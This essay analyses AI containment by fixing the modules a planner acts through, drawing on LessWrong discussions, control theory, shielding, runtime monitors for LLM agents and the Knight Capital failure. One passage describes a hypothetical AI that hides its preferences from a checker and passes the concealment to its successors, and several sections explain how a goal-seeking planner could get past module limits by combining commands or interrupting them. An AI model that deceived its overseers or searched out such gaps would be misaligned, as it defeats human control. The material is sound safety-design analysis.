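# Limiting an AI planner by fixing the modules it acts through

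## The proposal and what it claims

In AI safety, containment means building a system so that its effects stay within chosen boundaries, without relying on it to have good goals. One containment proposal splits an AI into two levels. The top level is a planner, which pursues the goal and issues commands. The lower level is a set of modules that each do one kind of work on command, such as steering a robot arm or picking out objects in a camera image. The planner can affect the world only through the modules. Engineers keep each module narrow, test it heavily and freeze it before the system starts to run, and they give the planner no way to change it. The hope is that a planner with a bad goal would have only harmless tools for pursuing it.

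The proposal is appealing because nobody has to look inside the planner to determine its goals, which is hard to do with a large neural network. The safety comes from modules simple enough to test. But engineers test the modules one at a time and then run them together, so the proposal's success depends on whether limits that hold for each module still hold for the whole system.

### The paperclip factory

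The proposal takes up a few lines in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. On 25 March 2021, a user named sxae posted a question there, *Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?* AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. sxae asked whether an AGI that understands its own workings and has the job of producing its own next version could pass a hidden flaw from each version to the next, as Ken Thompson described for compilers in 1984. Another copy of the post, on a personal website, links such a system to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a seed AI, which designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one.

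In sxae's example, a checking program queries the AI about which futures it values. The AI names futures full of suffering, and the checker instructs it to rate them very low in its next version. The AI could make that change, or it could build a version that keeps the old preference, gives the checker the expected reply, and passes the same concealment on to later versions. sxae argues that people could not tell which had happened by examining the new version, even if they had verified every input themselves.

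One commenter under the question doubted that an AI would bother. All its computing power would have to go to the task people had assigned, and an AI that spent some of it elsewhere would lose its place to one that did not. sxae answered that nobody can safely guess the goals of an emerging AGI, or guarantee what it will use its computing power for. The reply was that with tight enough bounds people can guarantee it, and the respondent went on to sketch a system with five layers:

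- Layer 0 handles robot movement: finding paths and manipulating objects.
- Layer 1 handles robot perception.
- Layer 2 lays out robots on factory floors.
- Layer 3 analyses the return on financial investments.
- Layer 4 is the executive. It issues commands to the layers below, and its builders train it on the number of paperclips made.

The product is a reference to the paperclip maximizer, a standard example in AI safety of a system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which can turn everything within reach into paperclips or paperclip machinery. Layer 4 is the planner, and layers 0 to 3 are the modules. The respondent leaves the paperclip goal unchanged, so any safety the factory has must come from the modules.

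The respondent gives no example, but an executive trying to increase output might ask layer 3 whether a second production line would pay for itself. It would then have layer 2 arrange the robots for the line and command layer 0 to make the movements that build it, while layer 1 reported where everything was. The executive would never move anything itself. If layer 0 cannot drive an arm above a certain speed, none of the executive's plans can include a faster arm movement.

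The respondent writes that if engineers design some of the lower layers well enough and prevent higher layers from modifying them, "we can restrict what actions the paperclip maximizer even is capable of doing."

The respondent adds little beyond this, and does not list any actions to rule out, explain how to stop the executive from altering the layers below it, or say which of those layers need the careful design. The last omission matters because the four modules do different kinds of things. Layer 0 pushes on physical objects. Layer 3, as the respondent describes it, only returns an analysis, so a limit on it would have to restrict what information it gives the executive, unless the builders also let it place orders and move money.

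The respondent's one technical remark is that modules should be "mostly well defined and well optimized", meaning that each network should be as sparse as its makers can get it, with only the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that its task needs, and should score better on its dataset than any other model of the same size. This presumably addresses sxae's question because a hidden function requires weights, and a network with none to spare has less room for one. But sparsity does very little to limit actions. A robot arm's controller could be sparse and highly accurate and still swing the arm into a person on command. Engineers would need to cap the arm's speed or force, or set a zone it cannot enter, and optimizing the controller for a dataset score does not provide these limits.

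### Commands and hard-wiring

A module's command set is all the instructions it accepts from the level above. Suppose one layout module accepts only instructions of the form "place a robot of type A at this grid square", and another accepts any paragraph of English. The second has a much larger command set, so its makers have far more to check before they can claim anything about how it behaves under every command.

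A module is hard-wired if its makers fix it before operation and the running system cannot alter it. Engineers may still replace it while the system is off. Hard-wiring rules out modification from above, which is any change to a module caused by a higher level of the same system, whether the planner rewrites the module's code, retrains it or swaps it for another. Hard-wiring does not make a module good, since it preserves the module's faults along with its limits.

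A commenter under sxae's question, who works on prototype autonomy systems, gives some reason to think a builder would lose little by freezing the lower parts of a system. Beneath the neural networks in such a machine is a lot of software, such as device drivers and a real-time operating system, whose only role is to execute a graph, which means taking inputs, running them through a network of connected components, and putting out control signals and logs. The commenter says that improvements nearly always change the graph, and that changing the software that executes it would not make the system faster and would usually make it fail outright, so an AI improving itself would have no reason to change that software.

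The account covers less of the paperclip factory than it seems to. The commenter expects people to keep improving the nodes of the graph, which are neural networks and algorithms. Robot perception is one such node. The factory proposal would freeze layers 0 to 3, which by this account are the parts that a self-improving system would have reason to rework.

### Reactors, fuses and bottlenecks

Gerald Monroe's *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, posted on LessWrong on 20 January 2018, three years before sxae's question, makes the engineering case that the paperclip answer leaves out. Monroe starts from machines that people already make safe by construction. Designers of nuclear reactors go to great lengths to ensure that, even in a meltdown, too little fissile material can gather in one place for a nuclear explosion. A reactor that always ran on the edge of a criticality accident would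 be lighter, simpler and more powerful, but they choose not to build one. Demolition crews insulate their wiring and keep the initiator locked up until everyone is at a safe distance. Electricians fit fuses or breakers that trip at a lower current than the wires can carry, isolate the circuits from one another, work out whether the insulation would survive the worst case, and add a margin.

Monroe's last example is hypothetical. If people ever build nanorobots that can copy themselves, they can keep the blueprints in ordinary large computers and give each nanorobot too little memory to store its own blueprint. The robots could then never multiply out of control.

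Based on these cases, Monroe proposes that engineers build AIs with "weak links and deliberate bottlenecks" in their cognitive paths. In Monroe's view, most automation needs no executive decision-making. The core of the AI can be a short piece of code that scores each possible action against the system's goals and outputs the one with the highest (or lowest) score. Monroe pictures a slow Python script on a small ARM computer, which cannot evolve out of control because it only picks a number from a list. Other AIs may design the subsystems around that core, but they too would be narrow optimisers that generate candidate networks, score them by a measure people chose and keep the best. Monroe thought in 2018 that this was enough for superhuman performance on individual tasks. Eric Drexler's designs for AI services share this preference for specialised systems. A commenter on Monroe's proposal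 complained that a more limited AI would be less useful.

The picking loop constrains the system less than Monroe suggests. Code that takes the maximum of a list is harmless in itself, but its output depends on what is in the list. If the list contains only "shut valve 3" and "open valve 3", the system can work only one valve. If a powerful subsystem fills the list with any action it can describe, and another scores them all accurately, the loop restrains nothing. The safety in Monroe's design comes from the range of actions on offer, which in the paperclip factory consists of the modules' command sets and what the modules do in response.

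The two proposals also differ in how much of the AI they limit. Monroe wants to limit all of it, including the decision-making core, so that no part has the awareness or motivation to try to get out of its box. The 2021 respondent puts an executive on top, places no limit on how capable it may become, and limits only the modules beneath it. The second proposal is more ambitious because it would let people keep a very capable planner, but it therefore relies more on the modules.

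### What a system wants and what it can do

Engineers can keep a machine from doing harm in two broad ways. They can shape its goal so that harmful actions score badly, or they can remove harmful actions from those available to it, whatever their score. (Saying that a system "wants" something means only that it selects actions by how far they advance some measure.) A boiler with its own cut-out is an example of the second approach. The cut-out prevents the thermostat from burning down the house, even if faulty wiring makes the thermostat call for heat without end.

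The exchange under sxae's question began with arguments about what an AI would want. One commenter asked why an AI would bother, and another saw nothing for it to gain by changing its lowest software. sxae's objection, that nobody knows what an emerging AGI would want, counts against both. It does not apply in the same way to the later paperclip answer, because the respondent already assumes a terrible goal and proposes to live with it.

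A drawback of this separation is that limiting only what a system can do leaves open any harm the engineers failed to foresee, and a planner with a bad goal may have strong reasons to find it. A system with the right goal would avoid such harms even if the engineers had never thought of them.

### Three claims

The respondent's one sentence about restricting actions contains three claims. The first is that each module has a module limit, meaning a property that it keeps whatever the planner commands, within stated assumptions. For instance, the arm stays below a certain speed as long as its load stays below a certain weight. The second is that the planner cannot change the modules. The first claim depends on this to stay true over time, because a planner that could edit the speed cap could raise it. The third is that the system as a whole is therefore limited, and cannot bring about the outcomes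 its designers meant to exclude.

The third claim does not follow from the first two alone, even if both are true. The first two describe what each module does by itself under any command. The third covers everything the planner can bring about by commanding all the modules, in any order, for as long as the factory runs. The first two claims leave out composition, the joining of modules into one system in which one module can use another's effects.

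A commenter on another LessWrong question, *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach?*, describes a robot tasked with removing a stuck bolt. The robot sprays a chemical that dissolves the bolt, and in a later step another substance reacts with the residue and gives off a toxic gas. Both steps were within the robot's limits. The commenter adds that a person doing the job needs to find only one sane plan, but someone who wants to stop an AI from doing harm must rule out every insane one. The example shows that steps can be acceptable individually but dangerous in combination. It does not show that fixed modules fail, because the robot runs on a large general-purpose network and its designers might have forbidden that chemical.

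Monroe's own precedents support this. Two pieces of uranium that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction can sustain one when pushed together, which is why the reactor designers' rule covers how much material can accumulate in one place, not whether a single piece is safe. The nanorobots are a harder case for Monroe because their limit applies to each robot's memory. A thousand robots that can exchange messages could each hold a thousandth of the blueprint, so the swarm would have the whole design while every robot stayed within its limit. To keep the guarantee, the designers would have to restrict communication as well as memory.

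Engineers in demanding fields usually need more than good components before they trust a system. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), nobody in these fields really counts on a device until it has gone through realistic full-scale tests, with measurements that match what a deep understanding of the system predicts. One exception was a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which worked the first time although its makers could not test it near the sun. They could, however, describe in detail the conditions it would meet there. By contrast, the paperclip factory's modules would meet whatever conditions the planner created, including those produced by the other modules.

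None of this makes the third claim false. In house wiring, limits on the parts carry over to the whole because electricians isolate the circuits, so a fault in one does not load the wires of another. A designer of fixed modules needs similar isolation or a way to check the combined system directly. Either way, the designer has to start by writing down which outcomes the planner must never be able to reach.

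## Stating what the planner must not be able to bring about

The claim that fixed modules restrict a planner is too vague to test until a designer states which commands the planner can issue, what each command can do to the world, and which outcomes the planner must not be able to bring about. Engineers who verify hardware and software have a standard way of writing this down, which also works for the paperclip factory.

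### Reachable and forbidden outcomes

A state describes the factory and its surroundings at one moment, in as much detail as the claim needs: where each arm is, what it holds, whether the gate is open, how much money is in the account. Call the state at switch-on s₀. Let C contain every module's commands, plus "wait", since the world changes even when the planner does nothing. For each state s and command c, the designer writes down next(s, c), the set of all states that could follow. There may be several, because a part may slip from the gripper or a person may walk in.

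The reachable outcomes, R, come from repeating one step. Start with s₀ alone. Add every state that some command could lead to from there, then every state that some command could lead to from those, and carry on until a round adds nothing new. In symbols:

R₀ = {s₀}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ together with every state in next(s, c), for every s in Rₖ and every c in C

R is the union of the sets Rₖ. F is the set of forbidden outcomes, the states the design is meant to rule out. The bound is R ∩ F = ∅, meaning that no state is in both sets.

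This statement does not mention the planner's goal. A planner, however capable, is a rule for picking the next command from what has happened so far, and every state it passes through lies in R. Conversely, each state in R can be reached by some sequence of commands, and some possible planner would issue that sequence. If R contains even one forbidden state, some planner could reach it, given the right chance events, such as parts slipping or people walking past. So the bound has to hold for every possible planner, including ones nobody expects to build. An engineer who runs the factory for a year without seeing a forbidden state has learned how one planner behaves, and retraining that planner would make the record much less useful.

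Checking a plan does not by itself stop an agent from breaking the rules when it carries the plan out. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. They had a model write a plan, checked it against formal rules before any tool ran, and then gave it to an agent to follow. The agent could still depart from the plan, and some plans never passed every check. On 50 airline-booking tasks, agents using GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 13 times with an unchecked plan and 12 times with a checked plan built from reusable parts. Adding a monitor that tested each call and blocked any that would break a rule reduced the count to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, the counts were 27, 22 and zero. The monitor's guarantee did not depend on which model chose the calls.

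Leaving a possible state out of next(s, c) is a worse mistake than including an impossible one. If engineers include states that could never follow, R comes out too large, and they may reject a safe design. But if they leave out a state that can follow, R comes out too small, and the bound can seem to hold even though the planner can reach F. In the example of the robot that dissolved a stuck bolt, a designer who recorded "bolt gone" as the result of spraying but omitted the residue would find no toxic gas anywhere in R.

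Some of the things people want to rule out depend on past actions and can't be detected from the current state alone. For example, an airline may require its agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer has not yet flown any leg of the trip. Just after the cancellation, the reservation looks the same whether or not the agent checked. He et al. therefore add a record of the past to the state: a step counter, a log of every call and its result, and a map of which results went into which later values. "Cancelled without checking" is then a state that F can contain.

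A designer who wants a duty to act to fit R ∩ F = ∅ must also give it a deadline. Another rule from He and colleagues requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. There is no single moment at which the agent has broken this rule, because it could always read the file later. The researchers therefore test for unmet duties when the task ends.

### Why fewer commands can reach just as much

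Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has an exact model of a planner that chooses among fixed skills. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, start from a Markov decision process. In this model an agent takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. They then add what they call options. An option has three parts:

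- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each low-level action while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for opening a door might start only where there is a door, reach for the knob, grasp and turn it, and stop once the door is open. A policy over options picks one option, lets it run until it stops, then picks another. In the factory, the options are the modules' skills and the policy over options is the planner.

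The paper's first theorem is that a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a well-defined decision process in which the choices take varying amounts of time. To plan in this process, the planner needs to know only where each option is likely to stop, how long it will take and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. That is too little for safety, because it leaves out the states the agent passes through before the option stops.

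Since every option consists of low-level actions, a planner limited to options can reach only states that it could also have reached by issuing those actions directly. Fixing the skills therefore never enlarges R, but it may not shrink R either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves around a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. It can move up, down, left or right, and each action goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. The researchers also supply eight hallway options, two for each room, that walk the agent to one of the room's exits. They note that when the goal is in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never completely solve the task, because none of them ends there. But in the learning experiment, an agent with only those options sometimes stumbled on the goal while running between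 hallways.

Because of the slips, any step can go in any of the four directions, and a hallway option keeps running while the agent is in the room, so the agent can move to any adjacent cell. Repeated steps can take it anywhere in the room, and the hallways lead to the other rooms. R with the hallway options is therefore the entire grid, as it is with the four actions, although the planner now has two choices in a room instead of four. If the middle cell had been forbidden, a designer who listed only where the options end would have wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't reach it.

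A planner with a reason to reach that particular cell can keep trying, even if it is unlikely to slip into it on any one attempt. If each crossing of the room had a 1% chance of passing through the cell, 500 crossings would have a more than 99% chance of doing so at least once.

Letting the planner interrupt a skill also adds states that it can reach. Sutton and colleagues give an agent seven controllers, each of which steers it straight toward one landmark. The best route that runs every controller to its end takes 600 steps. When the agent may switch controllers partway, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, along a path that the uninterrupted plan never follows. This improves the route for little extra effort, but it means that a designer of fixed modules has to count "stop" as a command and work out its effects. For example, if the executive can stop an arm at any moment, the arm may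 leave a load hanging over the walkway, which could not happen if it always finished its movements.

The number of commands is a poor guide to R in simpler cases too. A module with two commands, "write 0" and "write 1", can produce any computer file if the planner issues enough of them, while a lamp module with a thousand brightness settings can only change how bright the lamp is.

### Limits on a command, a total and an outcome

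Suppose the factory's modules accept 20 commands between them and the executive issues ten in a row. There are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about 10 trillion. A simulator that ran a million sequences every second would need almost four months to run them all, and about 130 years for sequences of twelve commands. Engineers can check fewer cases by tracking states instead, since many sequences lead to the same state. If their model of the factory has a million states, they can cover runs of any length by checking 20 million pairs of a state and a command. But the number of states also grows quickly. Four modules with 100 conditions each have 100 million joint conditions, and engineers cannot just check each module separately, because some new abilities appear only when the effects of two modules are present together.

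Designers therefore want limits inside the modules that hold for every sequence, without anyone having to test each one. The effect of a limit depends on what it applies to. Suppose the builders let layer 3, the investment module, place orders of up to $10,000 each. If the module can place 200 orders a day, the executive can spend $2 million a day without exceeding the cap.

To limit spending to, say, $50,000 a day, some module has to keep a running total and refuse any order that would exceed the limit. The total has to include orders that suppliers have not yet filled and spending by every other module, and the executive must not be able to reset it. The designer also has to decide what period the total covers, since $50,000 a day comes to more than $18 million a year.

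An outcome limit applies to the result itself, for instance that the factory never has more than 40 robots. Neither spending limit ensures this, because the executive could buy old robots cheaply, or buy parts and have layer 0 assemble them. No single module would have information about the whole process. Outcome limits come closest to what people care about, but they are the hardest for one narrow module to enforce.

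He and colleagues build a similar division into their system. A tool contract constrains a single call, regardless of earlier calls. For example, it may require a payment amount to be positive. A policy specification constrains a sequence of calls, so a call that satisfies its contract can still break the policy. For example, a policy may require the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

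On 1 August 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital had limits of all three kinds, yet it lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later penalised the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's automatic router was supposed to split each customer order into smaller ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but it responded to 212 small customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market.

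Knight had a cap on single orders that kept their price within 9.5% of the best price on the market. The cap did not limit the number of orders, and it did not apply to these 212 because they had arrived before the market opened. An old piece of code had also kept a running total of the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003, moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest the old code. In 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and an instruction meant for the new software triggered the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer had the count to stop it. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

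Finally, Knight had set a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limit. The SEC found that Knight also lacked a control comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which would have been a check on the total.

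Knight's failure came from a missed software update, not from any part of the system pursuing a bad goal, so it was a milder test than a planner that searches for gaps would be. It also shows why a designer has to compute R from what the modules actually block. A documented limit that blocks no command leaves next(s, c), and therefore R, unchanged.

### The translation objection

This all assumes that someone can write F down. The LessWrong post *alignment as translation* argues that this is the hard part. It reasons that as computing power and information become cheap, software can predict the physical world ever more accurately, and the remaining bottleneck is telling it what people want. People think in terms such as "tree" and "human", while the software may work with quantities that match none of these. The post compares the job to translating English into Korean for people who do not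 know they are supposed to be learning a language. An AI could do the translating, but someone would first have to explain to it, in its own terms, what a good translation is.

A commenter in the discussion proposed a way round this that closely resembles the paperclip factory. The commenter argued that the danger is an AI that is both fast and unpredictable, and that one system need not be both. Businesses and armies put slow, inventive strategy at the top and fast, obedient work at the bottom. In the proposed system, the top level would communicate only by changing the strategy or policy. It could not interrupt fine-grained decisions and would receive reports of them only afterwards. Since messages from the top are infrequent, people could check them on the way down without slowing the fast levels, provided the messages were in a language people can read.

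The ban on interruptions is a strength because of what interruption did in the landmark example. The poster replied that a system made of predictable parts can still be unpredictable. A Python interpreter always follows the rules of Python, but programmers are still surprised by what their programs do. Anyone checking an instruction has to understand what will happen when a module follows it, and someone still has to translate "safe" into the low-level terms the module works in.

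The commenter answered that the rules could be readable, that an interpreter does nothing surprisingly intelligent, and that trading systems already shut down automatically when the market moves too far. The poster replied that people know to watch for large market moves because they either foresaw the problem or had already survived it, and gave Knight Capital as an example. With an opaque and powerful AI, they might not survive the first mistake.

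The commenter and the poster are partly arguing about different things. The commenter is right that a fixed module that reliably follows its rule does not need rechecking every day, but this shows only that the module stays within its limit. The poster's objection concerns the list of forbidden outcomes and the effects of commands on the world, and human checks between the levels do not resolve it. For example, a supervisor could read each of 200 orders for wire and steel, understand every word, and approve a second factory without noticing.

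Another participant in the discussion defended rougher limits, such as making the AI act slowly and reversibly, arguing that they might eliminate about 95% of the problems and leave time to fix the rest. The poster expected most of the risk to lie in the remaining 5%, in rare cases that tests would miss. In a fixed-module design, how well an incomplete list of harmful states works depends partly on the planner. A list that covers 95% of them may protect well against accidents, but a planner that gains from a state missing from the list could steer towards it.

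### How far a narrow domain helps

The bound works without an exact translation of "safe". If F contains every harmful state, keeping the planner out of F prevents harm, however many harmless states F also contains. For example, a designer who cannot define injury in terms of sensor readings can forbid every state in which an arm moves while the safety gate is open. This rules out many harmless movements, but the modules can measure whether the arm is moving and the gate is open. Someone still has to judge whether an arm could injure a person while the gate is shut.

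Narrow tasks make such substitutes easier to find. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, argue that the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. They work with an agent that only resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to colleagues.

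In their method, the designer lists what each affected person values, turns each value into a possible loss, works out which of the system's actions could cause that loss, and derives a requirement. Here the requirement is that notification emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it. A program cannot check this directly, so the researchers replace it with a rule that all details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and that no email may contain data private to its recipient. A program can check this rule because a calendar records who is attending. The rule is broader than the original concern, since it also keeps details of a harmless lunch out of emails to colleagues who aren't attending, though the user can override it.

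Doshi and colleagues then built a formal model of such an agent and had a program search every run up to a fixed length. The program quickly found a run that leaked private data into an email when the model had no rules, but it found no violations once the rules were added. This result depends on correct labels, because the rule won't stop a private event from being emailed if a tool has marked it as public.

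Writing the rules is manageable at this scale. He and colleagues needed 24 formulas for airline reservations, 33 for retail orders and 41 for a set of file and document tasks, and spent a few hours on each set. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers checked them against the written policy clause by clause. When they later audited the results, they still found some rules encoded wrongly and others missing, and corrected them. Their agents broke none of the rules as written on 207 tasks with any of four models. That does not show that the rules were complete or that the agents did their jobs. On the file and document tasks, the agents succeeded between 9% and 19% of the time.

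Language models cannot yet do this translation reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models write descriptions in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, with correct grammar over 96% of the time but with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time on one benchmark. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) used a program that explores every reachable state to test specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. The strongest model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, and 26% when it was given the names the specification had to use. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex could often write working code for a problem it had failed to specify faithfully.

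Newer models may score much higher, but the survey also raises a problem that better scores would not remove. A benchmark tests a specification by comparing it with one known to be correct, and in a new domain nobody has one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the task into coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement appears in the formal rules, and faithfulness, meaning that each rule is justified by its requirement. It tests faithfulness by having a model describe each rule in plain language without seeing the original text, then comparing the description with that text. This can catch rules that differ from their source. A further check on recorded runs measures agreement with a model's reading of the policy, which could be mistaken.

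Rules are easier to write for the narrow domains in these experiments than for the factory. In airline booking, nearly everything that matters to a rule is in a database, and the airline has already written its policy down. Layer 0 is fairly similar, since engineers can state an arm's speed, force and working area in numbers and measure them. Layer 3 is much harder, because its orders affect suppliers, prices and people outside the factory, and no existing policy lists what must not happen to them. A designer could forbid all spending outside a short list of approved purchases, which is easy to check. But the executive chooses what to do with the wire after it arrives, so the designer would still need limits on the modules that handle it.

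## Designing modules that keep their limits whatever they are told

To set a bound on the whole factory, engineers need modules whose behaviour they can predict under every command, including ones no sensible planner would send. They can restrict the commands the planner can give a module, and they can build in a check that overrides any command that would break the module's limit. Keeping the limit depends mostly on the check, but the check is much easier to write when the commands are simple.

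### From menus to programs

A fixed menu is the easiest command set to analyse. Suppose a gripper accepts only "open", "close" and "hold", and engineers can distinguish 200 conditions it might be in, such as already holding a part or running short of air pressure. They can test all 600 combinations. But the planner can't request anything the menu leaves out, such as a half-closed grip for a fragile part.

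Typed parameters put numbers into a fixed template, such as "move to point (x, y) at speed v". If x and y each range up to 10 metres in steps of a millimetre, and v has 100 settings, the template covers 10 billion commands. That is too many to test one at a time, but they all go through the same equations, so an engineer who proves that the arm stays below 1 m/s for any permitted v has covered them all. A short program can also reject numbers outside the permitted range before a motor turns.

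The module and the planner have to read each message the same way. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2013) argues that a program should check a whole message against an exact grammar before it acts on any part of it. The grammar should be simple, because for complicated grammars no algorithm can determine in general whether two programs accept the same messages. Knight Capital's losses began when the same instruction triggered new software on seven servers and old code on the eighth. A module that checks a version number in each message can refuse instructions written for different software.

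If a module accepts free text, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰⁰ possible commands of 100 words, but interpreting them is a bigger problem than their number. A robot's response to "clear the walkway before the next shift" depends on the program that reads it, which today would usually be a language model. If the language model is inside the module, the module is no longer narrow, and any claim about how it behaves under every command becomes a claim about how a large neural network responds to every text. A designer who wants the convenience of English can put the language model on the planner's side of the boundary and have it turn each request into a typed command. Even if the model mistranslates a request, the module still receives a command that its makers have analysed.

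Program code lets a planner do the most and is the hardest kind of input to analyse. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. A module can still accept code if it refuses every program it cannot verify, including some harmless ones. The Linux operating system does this with eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside its core. Before Linux loads a program, a verifier traces what it could do and rejects it if it contains a loop that the verifier cannot show will end. This works well enough for very wide use, although researchers have repeatedly found errors in the verifier that let unsafe programs through.

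Designers also have to decide what a module does when it receives no valid command. An arm that ignores an out-of-range speed might continue at its old speed, which could be worse than following the command. A robot also needs a timer that stops it if the planner stops sending messages. These defaults belong in next(s, c) because a planner can trigger them deliberately by sending invalid commands or none.

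### Which layer has the last word

Rodney Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, a layered robot design in which the lower layers stay fixed but the upper ones can overrule them. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the one above that makes it head for distant places. Brooks built and debugged the lowest layer first and then never altered it, so it was hard-wired by the definition used here.

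But a higher layer could tap into a lower layer's connections and either block a signal for a set time or replace it with its own. In Brooks's robot, the lowest layer worked out a direction away from nearby obstacles and sent it to the motors. The wandering layer replaced that direction with one that combined avoidance and wandering. The robot still steered round obstacles because Brooks had written the upper layer to take them into account, not because the architecture required it.

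Brooks wanted robots that would keep working when a higher layer failed, and he had no reason to guard against a harmful one. In the paperclip factory, an executive with the same powers as his higher layers could bypass obstacle avoidance without changing any of the lower layer's code, so freezing that code isn't enough. The module that enforces the limit must be the last thing a command passes through before the motors, and the planner must have no way to insert a signal after it. Higher layers can be allowed to make a robot more cautious than the module requires, but not less cautious.

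### Safety controllers, shields and barriers

Control engineers have long needed to use software they could not fully verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) starts with the example of a student who can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a faster one. The student runs the fast program, uses a much simpler check to see whether its output is in order, and runs the slow program if it is not. The student also has to make sure that the fast program has not lost or changed any items.

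Sha's Simplex architecture does the same for machines. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, with a simple safety controller, whose behaviour has been proved, as backup. Engineers work out a recovery region, the set of all states from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its limits. Decision logic watches the machine's state and hands control to the safety controller if the next command could take the machine out of that region. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new control software and a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws.

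The guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does, so in the factory even a very capable planner can take that controller's place, while the module holds the decision logic and the safety controller. The guarantee depends on the physical model, on the sensors that report the state, and on the planner being unable to alter the decision logic or the safety controller. It does not cover productivity. If the planner keeps sending dangerous commands, the safety controller will stay in control and the work may not get done.

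For a machine with a finite list of states, a program can calculate the recovery region. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use this idea to restrict systems that learn by trial and error. The calculation runs in the opposite direction from the one for reachable outcomes. It starts with every state outside F and removes those in which no command is sure to be safe:

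W₀ = every state that is not in F

Wₖ₊₁ = every state s in Wₖ with at least one command c for which next(s, c) lies entirely within Wₖ

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W contains the states from which the module can stay out of F forever. The shield then permits a command c in state s only if next(s, c) lies within W. If the system starts in W, it can never reach F, whatever commands the planner sends.

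One of the paper's examples is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. In a simplified version, the tank holds 100 litres. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, has to stay open for three seconds. A shield has to refuse "open" at 95 litres, because three seconds of inflow could bring the tank to 101. A rule that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open then, and would detect the problem only at 99 litres, when the valve could no longer close in time.

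Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it lists the safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces a chosen action only if that action would break the rule. In a factory module, the list would be a menu that changes with the situation. Replacement keeps the interface simple, but a planner that knows the rule can trigger the substitute action on purpose. For example, it could make a robot brake in a doorway by ordering it to drive at the door frame.

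Listing states is impractical for a moving arm, whose position and speed vary continuously. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe an approach that replaces the list with a function h(x) of the state x. The function is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Suppose the machine moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f is what the machine does by itself, and g is the effect of the control signal u. The module then allows only signals that satisfy

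∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is how fast h is changing, and α is a positive constant the designer picks. (The general theory allows other functions of h on the right.) The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero. If the condition always holds, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so a machine that starts safe stays safe. When the planner requests a signal that breaks the condition, the module substitutes the nearest one that satisfies it, which a small computer can find many times a second.

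For example, suppose the module directly sets the speed of a cart that must stay at least half a metre from a wall. Let h = d − 0.5, where d is the cart's distance from the wall in metres. As the cart approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α equal to 1 per second, the cart may approach at up to 2.5 m/s when it is 3 metres from the wall and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. If the planner orders 2 m/s at 1 metre, the module reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s.

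The hard part is finding an h that leaves the module at least one permissible signal in every safe state, given the limits of its motors and brakes. The cart example assumes the module can choose its speed at will, but a heavy robot needs time and distance to slow down.

### Working out a stopping distance

Consider a mobile robot that travels at speed v, takes time t to notice an obstacle and start braking, and then slows at a constant rate a. It covers vt before the brakes act and v²/2a afterwards. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², it needs

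2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres

The module brakes fully whenever the clear distance ahead falls to this figure, regardless of the planner's command. In Sha's terms, full braking is the safety controller, and the recovery region contains every state in which the robot has at least its stopping distance clear in front of it.

The 0.7 metres holds only under its assumptions, and changing one of them can more than double it:

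| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
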